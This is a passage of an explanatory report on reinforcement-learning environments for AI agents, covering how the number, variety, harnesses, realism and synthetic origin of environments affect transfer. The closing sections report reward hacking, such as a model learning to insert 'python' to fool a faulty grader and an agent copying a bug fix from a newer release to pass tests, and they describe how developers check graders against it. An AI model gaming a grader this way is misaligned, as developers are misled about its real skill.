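Xu and colleagues also compared their models with published models that other groups trained from the same Qwen3 starting points. The table shows the averages for the 8-billion-parameter versions.

| Collection | Environments | Tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the added training) | – | – | 29.2 |
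| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 28.7 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 32.7 |
| ENVFACTORY | 85 | 2,575 | 33.4 |

The smallest collection gave the best result, and the largest left the model slightly worse than before. The groups used different training methods and unequal amounts of compute, so the environments alone do not explain the differences. Within each of the experiments above, the same process produced every environment, so a larger set was a larger sample of the same kind of environment. But across collections that different groups built in different ways, the number of environments is a poor guide to their value.

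### Reasoning puzzles and code

The 400 hand-written *RLVE* environments allow a cleaner test of the effect of the number of environments, because each one can generate as many problems as the training run needs. Zeng and colleagues held out 50 of them and drew 2,500 test problems from these. They trained four models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the remaining environments, with each set containing the smaller ones. One model had 7 billion parameters and no earlier reinforcement learning. The others had 1.5 billion parameters, and two of those had already had extensive reinforcement learning.

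Every model did better on the held-out environments as the training set grew, and the amount of data cannot explain this. All runs used the same setup, so compute was roughly equal, but the team did not match token counts across runs. Training also used dynamic sampling, so runs with fewer useful problems may have used more rollouts per step.

The same people wrote the held-out and training environments, which contained similar puzzles and algorithms. To test whether the skill carried further, the team used six standard benchmarks in mathematics, coding and logic. Training in all 400 environments produced the 3.37-point gain described earlier. In a second comparison, the team trained a different 1.5-billion-parameter model either in the 400 environments or on about 103,000 difficult mathematics problems, for the same number of steps. The model trained in the environments scored about two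 points higher on average. It unsurprisingly did better in coding and logic, but it also did better on most of the mathematics tests.

*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data and Curricula* (Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a developer with a fixed number of problems should put them all in one environment or divide them among several. In the first environment, the model writes a function that reproduces a set of example inputs and outputs. In the second, it sees a function and an output and must find an input that produces that output. In the third, it predicts a function's output from the input. In the fourth, it must find an input that makes a function fail a test.

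They trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 problems from the first environment alone, and separately on a mixture of 5,000 from each of the four. The model trained on the mixture did considerably better on two mathematics tests, although none of the training problems were mathematical. On coding, the single-environment model was slightly more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt, but the mixture-trained model solved more problems when each had ten attempts. Training in the single environment also led to overfitting on easy problems and hurt performance on medium-difficulty ones.

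The mixture also did better on these measures than 25,000 real problems from programming contests, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. In another experiment, Sancaktar's team increased the number of real contest problems from 25,000 to 81,000, but this made little difference, and performance levelled off early with both sets.

The comparison of one environment with four used the same number of problems but may not have used the same compute. Predicting a function's output could take a much shorter or longer answer than writing a function, and Sancaktar and colleagues do not report matching the number of tokens. The number of environments may also not have caused the improvement. Working out step by step what a program returns, without running it, resembles doing mathematics by hand, so adding that environment alone might have produced most of the improvement.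 A single mixture of four environments cannot rule this out. The separate random draws used by He and colleagues protect better against this problem, because a few especially useful environments would be unlikely to appear in every large set and no small one.

### How far the results can be trusted

He and colleagues defend the ranking of their exponents but do not claim that the values hold elsewhere. Their preliminary runs support that caution. They used these runs to measure how success changed as each input grew, so that they could choose the amounts at which to hold the other inputs fixed in the main experiments. Going from 64 to 512 environments raised success from 28.1% to 31.5%. According to the constants they later fitted, the same increase should have lowered the loss by about 0.35, which would have raised success to about 40%.

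The gains from the three inputs also differed much less in these runs than the exponents suggest. Eight times as many environments added 3.4 points, eight times as many tasks added 3.3, and going from 4 rollouts to 32 added 2.6. These gains rank the inputs in the order the team reports, and the extra rollouts also used far more compute. But the exponents, 0.41 for environments and 0.26 for tasks, suggest that environments have a large advantage, and at this end of the range they had hardly any. The comparison of one repository with eight does not have this problem because it uses measured success rates.

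A second limit is the number of structures that recombining parts can produce. He and colleagues' generator had four ways of running code or interacting, four families of tools, three output formats and eight types of state and error behaviour, which allow 4 × 4 × 3 × 8 = 384 distinct combinations. Adding combinations helped even after every option was covered. A set of 16 environments that included every option at least once reached 27.8%, a set of 48 that included every pair of options reached 31.6%, and a set of 256 reached 34.5%. But the plan for the team's largest budget called for 500 environments, so they had to make the last 116 by placing structures they had already used in different worlds. To go further, someone has to design new options or find new worlds, and more compute does not automatically provide either.

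The largest uncertainty is whether the results hold at larger scale. The token counts imply that one of the 8-billion-parameter runs took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. (He and colleagues report a much lower figure for their smallest model, 2.4 × 10¹⁸, which is hard to reconcile with so many tokens.) Training a frontier model takes well over 10²⁵ FLOP, including pretraining, so the experiments were smaller by a factor of roughly 100,000 or more. They were also short compared with other reinforcement learning. A whole run processed about 5 billion tokens, roughly as many as Xiaomi's main run processed in two steps.

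The direction of this bias is unclear. A frontier model has already been trained on a great variety of software in pretraining and earlier reinforcement learning, so it might learn less from another hundred environments. But a more capable model may also learn from complicated environments that are too hard for a small one. Within the range that He and colleagues tested, the effect did not shrink with model size. In mathematics, the exponent for environments was 0.38 for the model with 4 billion parameters, 0.41 for 8 billion and 0.43 for 14 billion, although these differences are about as large as the margins of error.

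In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a slightly larger model, with 30 billion parameters, that both wrote new environments throughout training and learned to act in them. It scored an average of 5.3 points higher across eight benchmarks than the best alternative with a fixed collection of environments, and the advantage was greater for larger models. However, the advantage cannot be attributed to the number of environments alone, because the method also steers new environments towards a suitable difficulty and spends compute on writing them and on playing each one both with and without a hint. A 30-billion-parameter model is also well short of the frontier, and He and colleagues leave testing their own plan on frontier models to future work.

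## Which kinds of variety carry over and which interfere

In most experiments that varied the number of training environments, adding more helped or did no harm. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception, in which the model's success in unfamiliar environments rose with the first few dozen training environments and then fell by about a third as more were added.

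### More environments, lower scores

Zhu and colleagues assembled 200 environments from existing collections. Each environment shows the model pictures, such as a Sudoku grid, an Othello board or a room seen from inside. They kept 30 environments for testing and trained Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model that accepts images and text, on increasingly large sets of the others, with each set containing the smaller ones.

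In the first version of the experiment, every run used 7,680 prompts with 16 rollouts each. Scores did not rise steadily with the number of environments, and sometimes they fell. But with a fixed budget, the model gets less practice in each environment as the set grows. If 160 environments share 7,680 prompts, each gets only 48.

The team therefore repeated the experiment with 256 prompts per environment, so that total training grew with the set. Success in held-out environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 environments and was 23.6% with 160, despite 2.7 times as much training. Success in training environments also fell, from 66.3% with 40 to 42.1% with 160. In the fixed-budget version, the team measured success in training environments on the 20 that all the sets shared. If it used the same 20 here, the model had practised each of them equally in both runs, so the other environments probably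 interfered.

These were small runs, and 60 is unlikely to be a general limit. Because the sets were nested, a few harmful environments among the later additions could also have caused much of the fall. Zeng and colleagues found no such peak with up to 256 environments, and neither did He and colleagues in their mathematics runs. But those environments presented everything as text, which Zhu's team found makes a difference.

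### Updates that pull in opposite directions

Training changes a model's weights along a gradient, the direction that raises its expected score fastest. Each environment has its own gradient, and training on a mixture roughly follows the average. To see whether two environments work against each other, Zhu and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity of their gradients g₁ and g₂:

cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|)

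A cosine of 1 means that the gradients point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposed. A small step along g₂ changes the expected score in the first environment in proportion to g₁ · g₂, so if the cosine is negative, practice in the second environment makes the model slightly worse at the first.

If the two environments' gradients are equally long and each update follows their average, the score in each environment improves at (1 + cos)/2 times the rate it would with that environment alone, where cos is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. For unrelated environments the cosine is 0 and the rate is half of what it would be alone, because the two share the training. With a cosine of −0.5 it is a quarter, and with a cosine of −1 the gradients cancel and the model learns nothing.

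The team then tested whether such conflicts come from the tasks themselves or from how they are presented to the model. It made text and image versions of six environments, including a small Sudoku, tic-tac-toe questions and puzzles about rotating a grid of numbers. In each format, it trained six models on one environment each and a seventh on all six.

With text, the separate models averaged 70.4% in their own environments and the mixed model averaged 69.5%. With images, they averaged 48.4% and 43.2%. The largest drop was in the image version of Sudoku, from 72.9% to 59.1%. Similarities between gradients were also more extreme for the image versions, and several were strongly negative, although the text versions had the same rules and goals.

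Interference reduced the benefit of training with images but did not eliminate it, since the untrained model averaged only about 22%. Some of the drop may also come from less practice in each environment. The team's standard setting gives every run the same total number of prompts, so the mixed model probably had about a sixth as much practice in each one. If a model learns more slowly from pictures than from text, that reduction would hurt the image version more.

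Reading the images was a large part of the difficulty. Adding a written description of the state to the image raised the untrained model's average success on single-step tasks from 13.5% to 31.7%. The conflicts may arise because each environment has its own visual style, and the model has to adapt the same visual processing to all of them.

Training transferred strongly between some environments. In the image version, training on the rotation puzzle raised success on a puzzle about reading a grid in a spiral from 18.8% to 45.8%, slightly more than training on the spiral puzzle itself did. Practice on one can thus largely replace practice on the other. This is useful for the model, but it means that the two puzzles add less variety than their number suggests.

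### Choosing environments by the abilities they exercise

Zhu and colleagues used these findings to choose a smaller training set. Their method starts by working out which abilities each environment requires:

1. Qwen3-VL-4B and a stronger model, Gemini-3-Flash, each make 20 rollouts in the environment, which gives a mixture of successes and failures.
2. GPT-5 divides each rollout into short, meaningful pieces of behaviour, such as "identifying the target position", and merges pieces that differ only in wording. People check the divisions and remove vague ones.
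3. The method drops abilities that appear less than 10% of the time. GPT-5 sorts the rest into core abilities, such as planning a path, and soft ones, such as formatting an answer.
4. The resulting profile lists the abilities, how often each one occurs and how often one follows another.

The 200 profiles contained 72 core abilities in total. The selection then starts from an empty set and repeatedly adds the environment with the highest gain:

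gain = new coverage − redundancy − conflict

New coverage is the total weight of the abilities a candidate environment adds that no chosen environment has yet, with core abilities weighing more than soft ones. Redundancy is the similarity between the candidate's profile and the most similar profile already in the set. Conflict is the size of the most negative gradient cosine between the candidate and any chosen environment, or zero if none is negative.

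For example, if each core ability has a weight of 1, a candidate with two new core abilities, a redundancy of 0.7 and a conflict of 0.5 has a gain of 0.8. A candidate with one new core ability, a redundancy of 0.1 and no conflict has a gain of 0.9, so the method picks it first. Selection stops once the set covers every core ability, which took 30 environments.

The next table compares scores on the 30 held-out environments for this set and for alternatives with the same training budget. These scores come from a different experiment than the rising and falling curve above, so they are comparable only with each other.

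| Training environments | Number | Single-step tasks | Multi-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| Whole training pool | 170 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| Random, spread across categories | 30 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| Most varied descriptions | 30 | 16.3 | 8.3 |
| Most varied code | 30 | 18.6 | 9.9 |
| Ability method | 30 | 21.0 | 12.2 |
| Ability method, ignoring redundancy | 41 | 18.6 | 11.0 |
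| Ability method, ignoring conflict | 34 | 18.5 | 6.8 |

Training on the whole pool or the random set made the model worse at multi-step tasks. So did training on the 34 environments that the ability method chose when it ignored conflict, even though they covered all the same core abilities. Choosing environments with very different descriptions helped little, perhaps because two games can have different stories and still require the same skills.

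A larger budget narrowed the gap but did not close it. With 256 prompts per environment, the model trained on the whole pool scored 20.5 on single-step tasks and 9.8 on multi-step tasks, despite about 5.7 times as much training as the model trained on the chosen set. The single-step difference is too small to mean much, but 140 more environments and several times the compute brought no improvement over a good selection of 30, so a count of 170 would greatly overstate the pool's value for training.

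The chosen set also helped models that were not used to select it. On multi-step tasks, an 8-billion-parameter version of the same model scored 17.0 with the chosen set and 12.5 with the whole pool. InternVL3-8B, a model from a different family, scored 11.8 with the chosen set and 8.4 with the random one. The method needs extra compute because it uses rollouts and gradients from every candidate. Its profiles might also be used to measure variety, instead of counting environments.

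The order of training also matters. Zhu and colleagues gave the model written descriptions, hints and rules alongside the images, then removed them in stages as it improved. Within each stage, the problems grew larger. This training order raised the multi-step score from 12.2 to 16.8 with the chosen set and from 7.1 to 9.0 with the random one. A poor mixture therefore does less damage if the model first learns the tasks in an easier form, though the random set still left it slightly below its starting point.

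### What one environment teaches about another

Text environments can also interfere with each other. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models in one environment at a time and tested them in all five: WebShop (an online shop), SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting items as in Minecraft), ALFWorld (household chores) and BabyAI (instructions in a grid of rooms). The table shows how many points the 7-billion-parameter model gained or lost through training.

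| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

The larger model gained 41 points on average in the environment it had trained in, but only 3.4 in the others. The smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, gained 51 and 3.3 points respectively. Skill carried over much better between tasks in the same environment. Training only on WebShop's easier tasks raised the larger model's score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

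The biggest gain across environments was from training on SearchQA to testing on WebShop, plausibly because the model had learned to search better. The untrained model tended to paste the customer's whole request into the shop's search box. After practice with a search engine, it searched for the key details and was better at picking them out of the results.

Training in BabyAI had the opposite effect, cutting the WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the valid actions at every step. Xi and colleagues conclude that the model came to rely on the list and could no longer choose valid actions properly without it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. Whether two environments conflict seems to depend partly on the model, so it is hard to draw up a fixed list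 of compatible environments.

Training in a second environment did not usually erase what the model had learned in the first. After training on WebShop and then TextCraft, the model scored 82.5 on TextCraft, compared with 80.9 after TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. Scores fell mainly in environments the model had not trained in. For example, when the model trained on BabyAI after TextCraft, its WebShop score fell from 38.3 to 23.0.

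Training order also affected scores in these unpractised environments. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave scores 15.6 points higher on TextCraft and 10 points higher on ALFWorld than the reverse order. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI's detailed feedback makes it a good first stage and that SearchQA's stricter rules make it a good second one. Two developers could therefore get different models from the same environments and the same compute if they trained in different orders.

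### Does practice in coding improve other work?

Companies have much larger collections, but their published results on transfer are mixed. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that DeepSeek trained on about 24,700 coding tasks, 50,300 web-search tasks, 5,900 tasks in a code notebook and 4,400 general tasks. The general tasks came from 1,827 synthetic environments, each with its own data and tools. In one task, the model has to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any hotel or restaurant, with a meal budget that depends on the price of the hotel.

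To test whether skill from the synthetic environments carries over, the team took a version of the model from before reinforcement learning and trained it only on the general tasks. Its scores rose substantially on three tests of tool use, including one on customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an earlier model whose agentic training covered only code and search, did no better on these tests than the version without reinforcement learning.

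The general tasks made up only about 5% of the agentic tasks, so a total count would hardly reveal whether a developer had included them. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the environments, because DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp came from a separate training run and the report on the two models does not mention matching their compute.

Xiaomi found much wider benefits from training on coding. As it trained one of its earlier models in about 120,000 coding environments, the model improved at coding and also at other kinds of agent work, mathematics and general reasoning.

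The two results may be compatible. A coding agent learns to keep going through a long task, read error messages and check its work, which should help a little almost everywhere. But it gets no practice in asking a customer for a missing booking number or applying a refund policy. DeepSeek's synthetic environments, where the agent must use unfamiliar tools and satisfy many conditions at once, are closer to the customer-service test. The large gain in transfer from SearchQA to WebShop fits this pattern, since the two environments need the same skill.

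Scale may also explain part of the difference. Xiaomi used nearly five times as many coding tasks as DeepSeek, and a benefit too small to notice after 25,000 tasks could be visible after 120,000. Xiaomi also compared its model with an earlier version of itself, which shows that coding practice helped but not that it helped more than other practice would have. Neither company has published an experiment that trains the same model on code, on general tasks and on a mixture of the two with equal compute, which would settle the question.

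Both companies also train specialist models separately and then combine their skills. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes specialists in six fields, including mathematics, agentic coding and agentic search. A single model trained on their output is slightly weaker than the specialists at first, but catches up after further reinforcement learning on all the fields together. Xiaomi's combined model learned directly from its specialist teachers. It came close to the best teacher or surpassed it on most tests, but scored 45.4% on a web-browsing test where the best teacher scored 51.7%. Large developers can evidently mix very different environments without losing much performance, but this takes additional training.

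### Tasks, rules, worlds and harnesses

These studies vary different things, all called environments. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) try to separate them in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, a position paper that reports no new training experiments. Their definition of an environment is close to Luo and colleagues', but they call it a set of rules and include what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. A new task can change the goal or the starting conditions but not these rules.

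A developer can accordingly collect more rollouts of the same tasks, write more tasks under the same rules, or create new rules. To decide whether rules are really new, Zhang and colleagues look at the probability

K(o′, y | h, a)

where h is everything that has happened so far, a is the agent's next action, o′ is what it then observes and y is the feedback. If two environments give the same probabilities for every history and action, no agent can tell them apart, however different their code. Moving a simulated shop to another database, for example, creates nothing new if every page looks and behaves as before. Removing prices from the search results does, because the agent now has to open each product to compare them.

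They argue for new rules because an agent can do well under a single set by learning one fixed strategy. If the rules keep changing, the agent has to find out how each environment works and adjust, so it practices adapting. This fits the BabyAI result, since an agent that always receives a list of valid actions has no reason to learn to manage without one.

One objection is that many commercial agents will only ever work in one stable setting, where a wider range of tasks may be all they need. Zhang and colleagues largely agree, and limit their claim to agents that must cope with changing rules. Another objection is that agents may learn the quirks of artificial environments instead of skills they can use in real software. They reply that generated environments can complement real data, because real software rarely offers repeated, controlled changes of rules. That is a reasonable argument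 for including generated environments, but it doesn't show that skills learned in them carry over to real software.

The definition also leaves out an important kind of variety. A second code repository on the same type of machine arguably has the same rules as the first but different starting files, so the definition would count it as a new task. He and colleagues call it a new world, and in their experiments new worlds improved results faster than new structures within a world. An agent in an unfamiliar repository has to find its way around, even though the commands work as before. The table applies the distinctions to the bug-fixing agent.

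| What varies | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A different bug | Repository, commands and feedback |
| Rules | The machine forgets settings after each command | Repository and bug |
| World | A different repository | Commands and kind of feedback |
| Harness | The editing tool has a different name | Repository, bug and what the tools can do |

The rules and the harness overlap. If an agent sees only shortened versions of long outputs, it faces the same difficulty whether the machine or the harness shortened them, and either change would create a new environment under Zhang and colleagues' definition. This is another reason published totals of environments are hard to compare.

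### The same work through different harnesses

Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, varied only the harness. They divided it into five parts: the standing instructions, the tools, the form in which results come back, the handling of long histories and the working procedure. Each part had three versions. For instance, the tools could have their normal names, other descriptive names or meaningless names, and the last two versions also included some useless tools. The combinations made 3⁵ = 243 harnesses.

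The team trained on just 18 of the harnesses, chosen so that each version of a part appeared in six of them and each pair of versions from two different parts appeared in exactly two. Two parts with three versions each make nine pairs, so a balanced set must contain a multiple of nine harnesses. By a standard result on such designs, balancing all five parts takes at least 1 + 5 × (3 − 1) = 11 harnesses, so the smallest possible set has 18.

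Every run had 300 steps, with 16 tasks per step and eight rollouts per task, and all runs drew on the same 13,500 office-style tasks on files. Compute was therefore roughly equal, although a harness that requires a written plan or adds text to each result can lengthen the rollouts. The table gives a 4-billion-parameter model's success rates on one set of test tasks. The team tested the model in 18 combinations it had not trained in, and in Claude Code, which was not built from these parts.

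| Training harnesses | Unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.3 | 39.0 |
| 3, covering every version once | 48.8 | 43.8 |
| 18, random | 47.9 | 42.8 |
| 18, balanced | 52.8 | 45.4 |

On these tasks, three well-chosen harnesses produced most of the gain and did slightly better than 18 random ones. On a second set of tasks, the three produced only about a third of the gain in unseen combinations, where the random 18 scored about two points higher. The three and the random 18 were level in Claude Code. Training on all 243 harnesses gave lower scores than training on the balanced 18, even though the 243 included the combinations used for testing. Bai and colleagues attribute this to redundancy under a fixed budget. Each run had 4,800 task slots, or about 267 per harness with 18 harnesses and only about 20 with 243, so the model may have had too little practice in each. Unlike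 Zhu's team, they did not repeat the run with a budget that grew with the number of harnesses, so it is unclear whether training on all 243 would have scored higher than the balanced 18 with a larger budget.

The advantage over a single harness depends on which one the developer picks. Across three sets of test tasks in Claude Code, models trained with the balanced set of 18 averaged 37.2%, compared with 28.6% for those trained with only the team's basic harness. The best of three other single harnesses reached 36.1%. The balanced set led by more in the unseen combinations, 40.9% to 35.8%. A developer with one demanding harness may get much of the benefit, at least for some outside software.

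The weakness of single-harness training is hard to detect when the model is tested only in the harness it was trained in. In the basic harness, a 30-billion-parameter model succeeded 59.8% of the time after single-harness training and 59.6% after training on the balanced set. In the unseen combinations, the success rate was 48.1% after single-harness training and 58.6% after training on the balanced set.

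## How much realism and sound grading matter

The experiments above mostly count every environment equally, but two environments for the same kind of work can differ greatly in value. A copy of a travel site may behave like the original, or it may show a different price at checkout than in the search results. Its grader may check the whole booking or only that a confirmation page appeared.

### Does realistic practice carry over better?

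Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, looked for features of an environment that predict how well a model trained in it does elsewhere. They used four text environments: WebShop (an online shop), ALFWorld (a household simulation), SciWorld (simulated laboratory experiments) and Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing a box across a grid without getting it stuck). Xi and colleagues' transfer experiments also used WebShop and ALFWorld.

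The team trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in one environment at a time for 150 steps and tested it in the other three. For the main comparison, they first trained the model to imitate example rollouts, because otherwise it almost never succeeded in SciWorld.

They measured two features of each environment. They used average observation length, in characters, as a proxy for how much information the agent has to sort through. They used the average number of steps in a rollout as a proxy for how much planning is required, counting each failed rollout as 50 steps, the limit. The last column of the table averages the changes in success rate in the three environments the model had not trained in.

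| Trained in | Characters per observation | Steps per rollout | Average change elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 |

All 12 scores outside the training environment fell, but they fell least after training in the two environments that scored fairly high on both measures. Realism did not explain the order, since the abstract puzzle caused smaller losses than the shop and the simulated household. Because no score rose, the study does not show which environments produce gains.

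Four environments are also too few to establish a pattern. Liu and colleagues rate SciWorld's planning demands as high and ALFWorld's as medium, though rollouts in the two environments differ by only 1.5 steps. They call their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

Another possible explanation is that a model forgets more when it learns more. Training in ALFWorld raised the score there by 60.6 points, while the equivalent gains were 35.7 points in Sokoban and 20.2 in SciWorld. To test this, the team doubled the training in Sokoban. The gain there rose to 68.4 points, and Sokoban still ranked ahead of ALFWorld and WebShop overall. However, the Sokoban model's score in SciWorld fell from 13.0% to 9.7%, slightly below the ALFWorld model's 10.0%. The team's most striking example, in which training on a grid puzzle preserved laboratory skills better than training in a simulated household,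 therefore did not hold with longer training.

A second experiment provides better evidence because it changes one environment instead of comparing different ones. In half of the rollouts, the team added irrelevant text to the observations, such as a remark that the wall is painted blue. The goals, actions and scoring stayed the same. This raised the combined success rate in the other environments in all six comparisons, by 6% to 33% in relative terms. For example, after training in WebShop, the model scored 25.8% in ALFWorld with the added text and 17.0% without it. Practice at separating relevant from irrelevant information therefore seems to improve performance in other environments.

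The choice of environment still mattered less than whether the model could reason in writing before each action. The model trained in ALFWorld scored 30.5% in WebShop with reasoning and 1.0% without it.

### What builders mean by realism

People who build and buy environments put much more weight on fidelity. A researcher at an AI laboratory told Barber and Denain that there are good reasons to train on copies of websites. But the researcher said that people tend to have a model write a buggy copy, and that this has produced a large number of "useless bad environments".

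The two sides mostly mean different things by realism. Liu and colleagues compared subject matter, such as a kitchen and a grid of squares, while the researcher was complaining about how environments behave, such as a search filter that returns the wrong listings. Sokoban looks nothing like office work, but its rules are clear and always apply. A website copy can look exactly like the original and still teach an agent that a button does nothing when it works on the real site.

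Liu and colleagues wanted to preserve skill in environments the model had never seen, but a customer whose agent will file expenses in one particular product wants it to learn that product's menus and error messages, which puzzles can't teach. This helps explain why customers pay many times more for close replicas. The experiment with added text also gives some support for building them, because real pages are full of irrelevant menus and notices that a quick copy leaves out.

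A position paper from the Chinese company Alibaba proposes yet another standard. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue that an environment's answers should be stable and that an independent source should be able to confirm them. If each step of a task gives a correct result with probability δ, independently of the others, then a task with k steps succeeds on the first attempt with probability at most

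δ^k

With δ = 0.9 and six steps, a model that made no mistakes would succeed in only 53% of its training rollouts, and the failures would push it away from correct behaviour. Long tasks need much more reliable environments. Even at δ = 0.99, the same model would complete a 50-step task only about 61% of the time.

Ding and Wang use δ to measure correctness, not just consistency, so an environment that always gives the same wrong answer scores zero. Many live websites also score poorly because they shuffle or personalise their results. A good training environment may therefore need to be more orderly than a live website, but an agent that never encounters a failed request will not learn to recover from one. Developers can include such failures deliberately, as long as the grader has an accurate record of what happened.

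The paper also argues that commercial supply platforms should provide better training signals than simulations. It proposes to test this prediction, which comes from a company that runs such platforms.

### What synthetic data is worth

Developers increasingly use models and programs to generate environments, which makes it important to know how much a generated one is worth. He and colleagues estimated this with their scaling law. They trained on mixtures of real and synthetic data and calculated how much real data would have given the same result:

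effective amount = real amount + κ × synthetic amount

κ (kappa) is the number of real environments that one synthetic environment is worth. The best environment generator, AWM, had a κ of 0.71 when real and synthetic environments were used in equal numbers. A developer with 128 real environments and 128 from AWM would get about the same benefit as from 219 real ones.

| Synthetic part | Value of one unit (κ) | Synthetic units per real unit at which success falls 5% below real data alone |
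|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| Tasks | 0.51–0.57 | 3.4 |
| Rollouts | 0.31–0.42 | 1.4 |

The first row is for AWM. The other values of κ cover three methods each, and the ratios are for one representative method.

Adding synthetic data helped at first, then helped less, and eventually did harm. Success peaked at about 2.4 synthetic environments per real one and fell below the result for real data alone at about 8.5. For rollouts, these ratios were 0.4 and 1.1. The task ratio is only approximate because the published estimates are inconsistent. They put the fall below the real-data result at 4.0, but a 5% drop below that same result at 3.4.

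He and colleagues attribute the order to how much outside checking each kind of data gets. A synthetic environment is code that an interpreter runs at every step of every rollout, so a call to a nonexistent function produces an error immediately. A synthetic task gets a weaker check. A grader may be able to verify the answer even if the task is unlike anything a user would ask for. Synthetic rollouts come from the model itself, so training on them can reinforce its existing tendencies and mistakes.

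Doubling the ratio of synthetic to real data also increased the measured distance between the two by about 37% for environments, 54% for tasks and 88% for rollouts. A Llama model gave similar figures.

However, code that runs can still be wrong. An interpreter can detect that a copied shop has crashed, but not that it charges the wrong tax. The experiments mostly avoided this problem because they covered only mathematics and code, where the environment is a Python server and Python itself produces the results. The value of 0.71 may therefore be too high for copies of office software.

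The baseline is also uncertain, because the 256 environments that served as real data appear to have come from a generator, in which case the experiment compared two kinds of artificial environment. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, the 526-environment collection that left the model slightly worse than before also came from AWM. The ranking of environments, tasks and rollouts is more reliable than the values, because it held when the team reduced eight of the methods to the same basic steps.

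### How a faulty grader teaches the wrong skill

Even an environment that perfectly copies a product is of little use if its grader rewards the wrong thing. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said soundness matters most, meaning that a high score must show that the model did the task. Getting a high score without doing the task is called reward hacking.

Suppose a faulty grader for arithmetic problems accepts any answer that contains the word "python". The model gets a hard problem wrong eight times, but two of the answers happen to include the word. Only those two score 1, so training makes everything in them more likely, including the word. On the next problems the word appears more often and earns more reward. Eventually every answer contains it and scores 1, so the training signal disappears. The developer sees an excellent pass rate, and the FLOP count includes all of this training.

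*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment by Egashira and colleagues with this fault. A model trained with a correct grader solved 85.6% of the problems, and one trained with the faulty grader solved 0.6%. When the opening word "Certainly" triggered the fault instead, the model solved 64.3%. Models did not come to rely on a fault that worked only half the time, because using it gave too small an advantage.

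Random mistakes are much less harmful, since the model cannot learn to cause them. Let ρ⁺ be the probability that the grader accepts a wrong answer and ρ⁻ the probability that it rejects a right one. The average difference in score between right and wrong answers is then

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

J is the share of right answers a grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, so a perfect grader has a J of 1. If the grader accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, J is 0.7, and the scores still favor right answers, but less strongly. At J = 0 the scores carry no information about correctness, and below 0 they favor wrong answers.

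In one surveyed study, a 7-billion-parameter model reached 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the grader reversed its scores on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% when the scores were correct. A Llama model collapsed with only 30% reversed, so tolerance varies between models. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that reversing test results for up to 15% of whole groups of rollouts lowered coding performance by less than two points. But that experiment drew new errors each time the model returned to a task, whereas real test suites tend to have fixed gaps and accept the same wrong program every time.

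In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how gaps in a grader's tests affect training. Zhang trained a small coding model twice on the same 250 short tasks, for the same number of steps. One run was graded with the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other with about 105 automatically generated tests per task. The original tests inflated the training score by 8.4 points, and about 48% of the solutions that passed them but failed the generated tests were definitely wrong. But the two models' scores on held-out tasks differed by only 0.2 points.

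The model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training, and their share did not grow. A likely reason is that each gap concerned only one task, so a wrong program that passed on one task did not help on the next, whereas the word "python" worked on every task. Zhang found similar results in two other small models, but all three had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for only a few hundred steps.

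More capable models may find more of the gaps in grading. Gupta and Joshi cite a model-based grader that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Filtering tasks by pass rate does not solve this, because a shortcut that the model finds in a third of its rollouts produces the mix of passes and failures that the filter selects for.

### How developers check their graders

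Reward hacking in agentic work often means finding the answer somewhere it should not be available. In Xiaomi's examples, an agent that had to fix a bug installed a newer release of the program and copied the fix from it. The tests passed, but the agent had practised looking up a solution instead of debugging.

Xiaomi checks its coding tasks in several ways before training:

1. Where a reference solution exists, the tests for the bug must fail without it and pass with it. The results must stay the same across eight reruns.
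2. A coding agent attempts each task four times. A second agent reads the attempts, judges which ones meet the specification and compares its verdicts with the scores. A disagreement suggests that the tests are too loose or too strict.
3. Engineers remove leftover files and later versions of the code that could reveal the answer, and they block access to the network.
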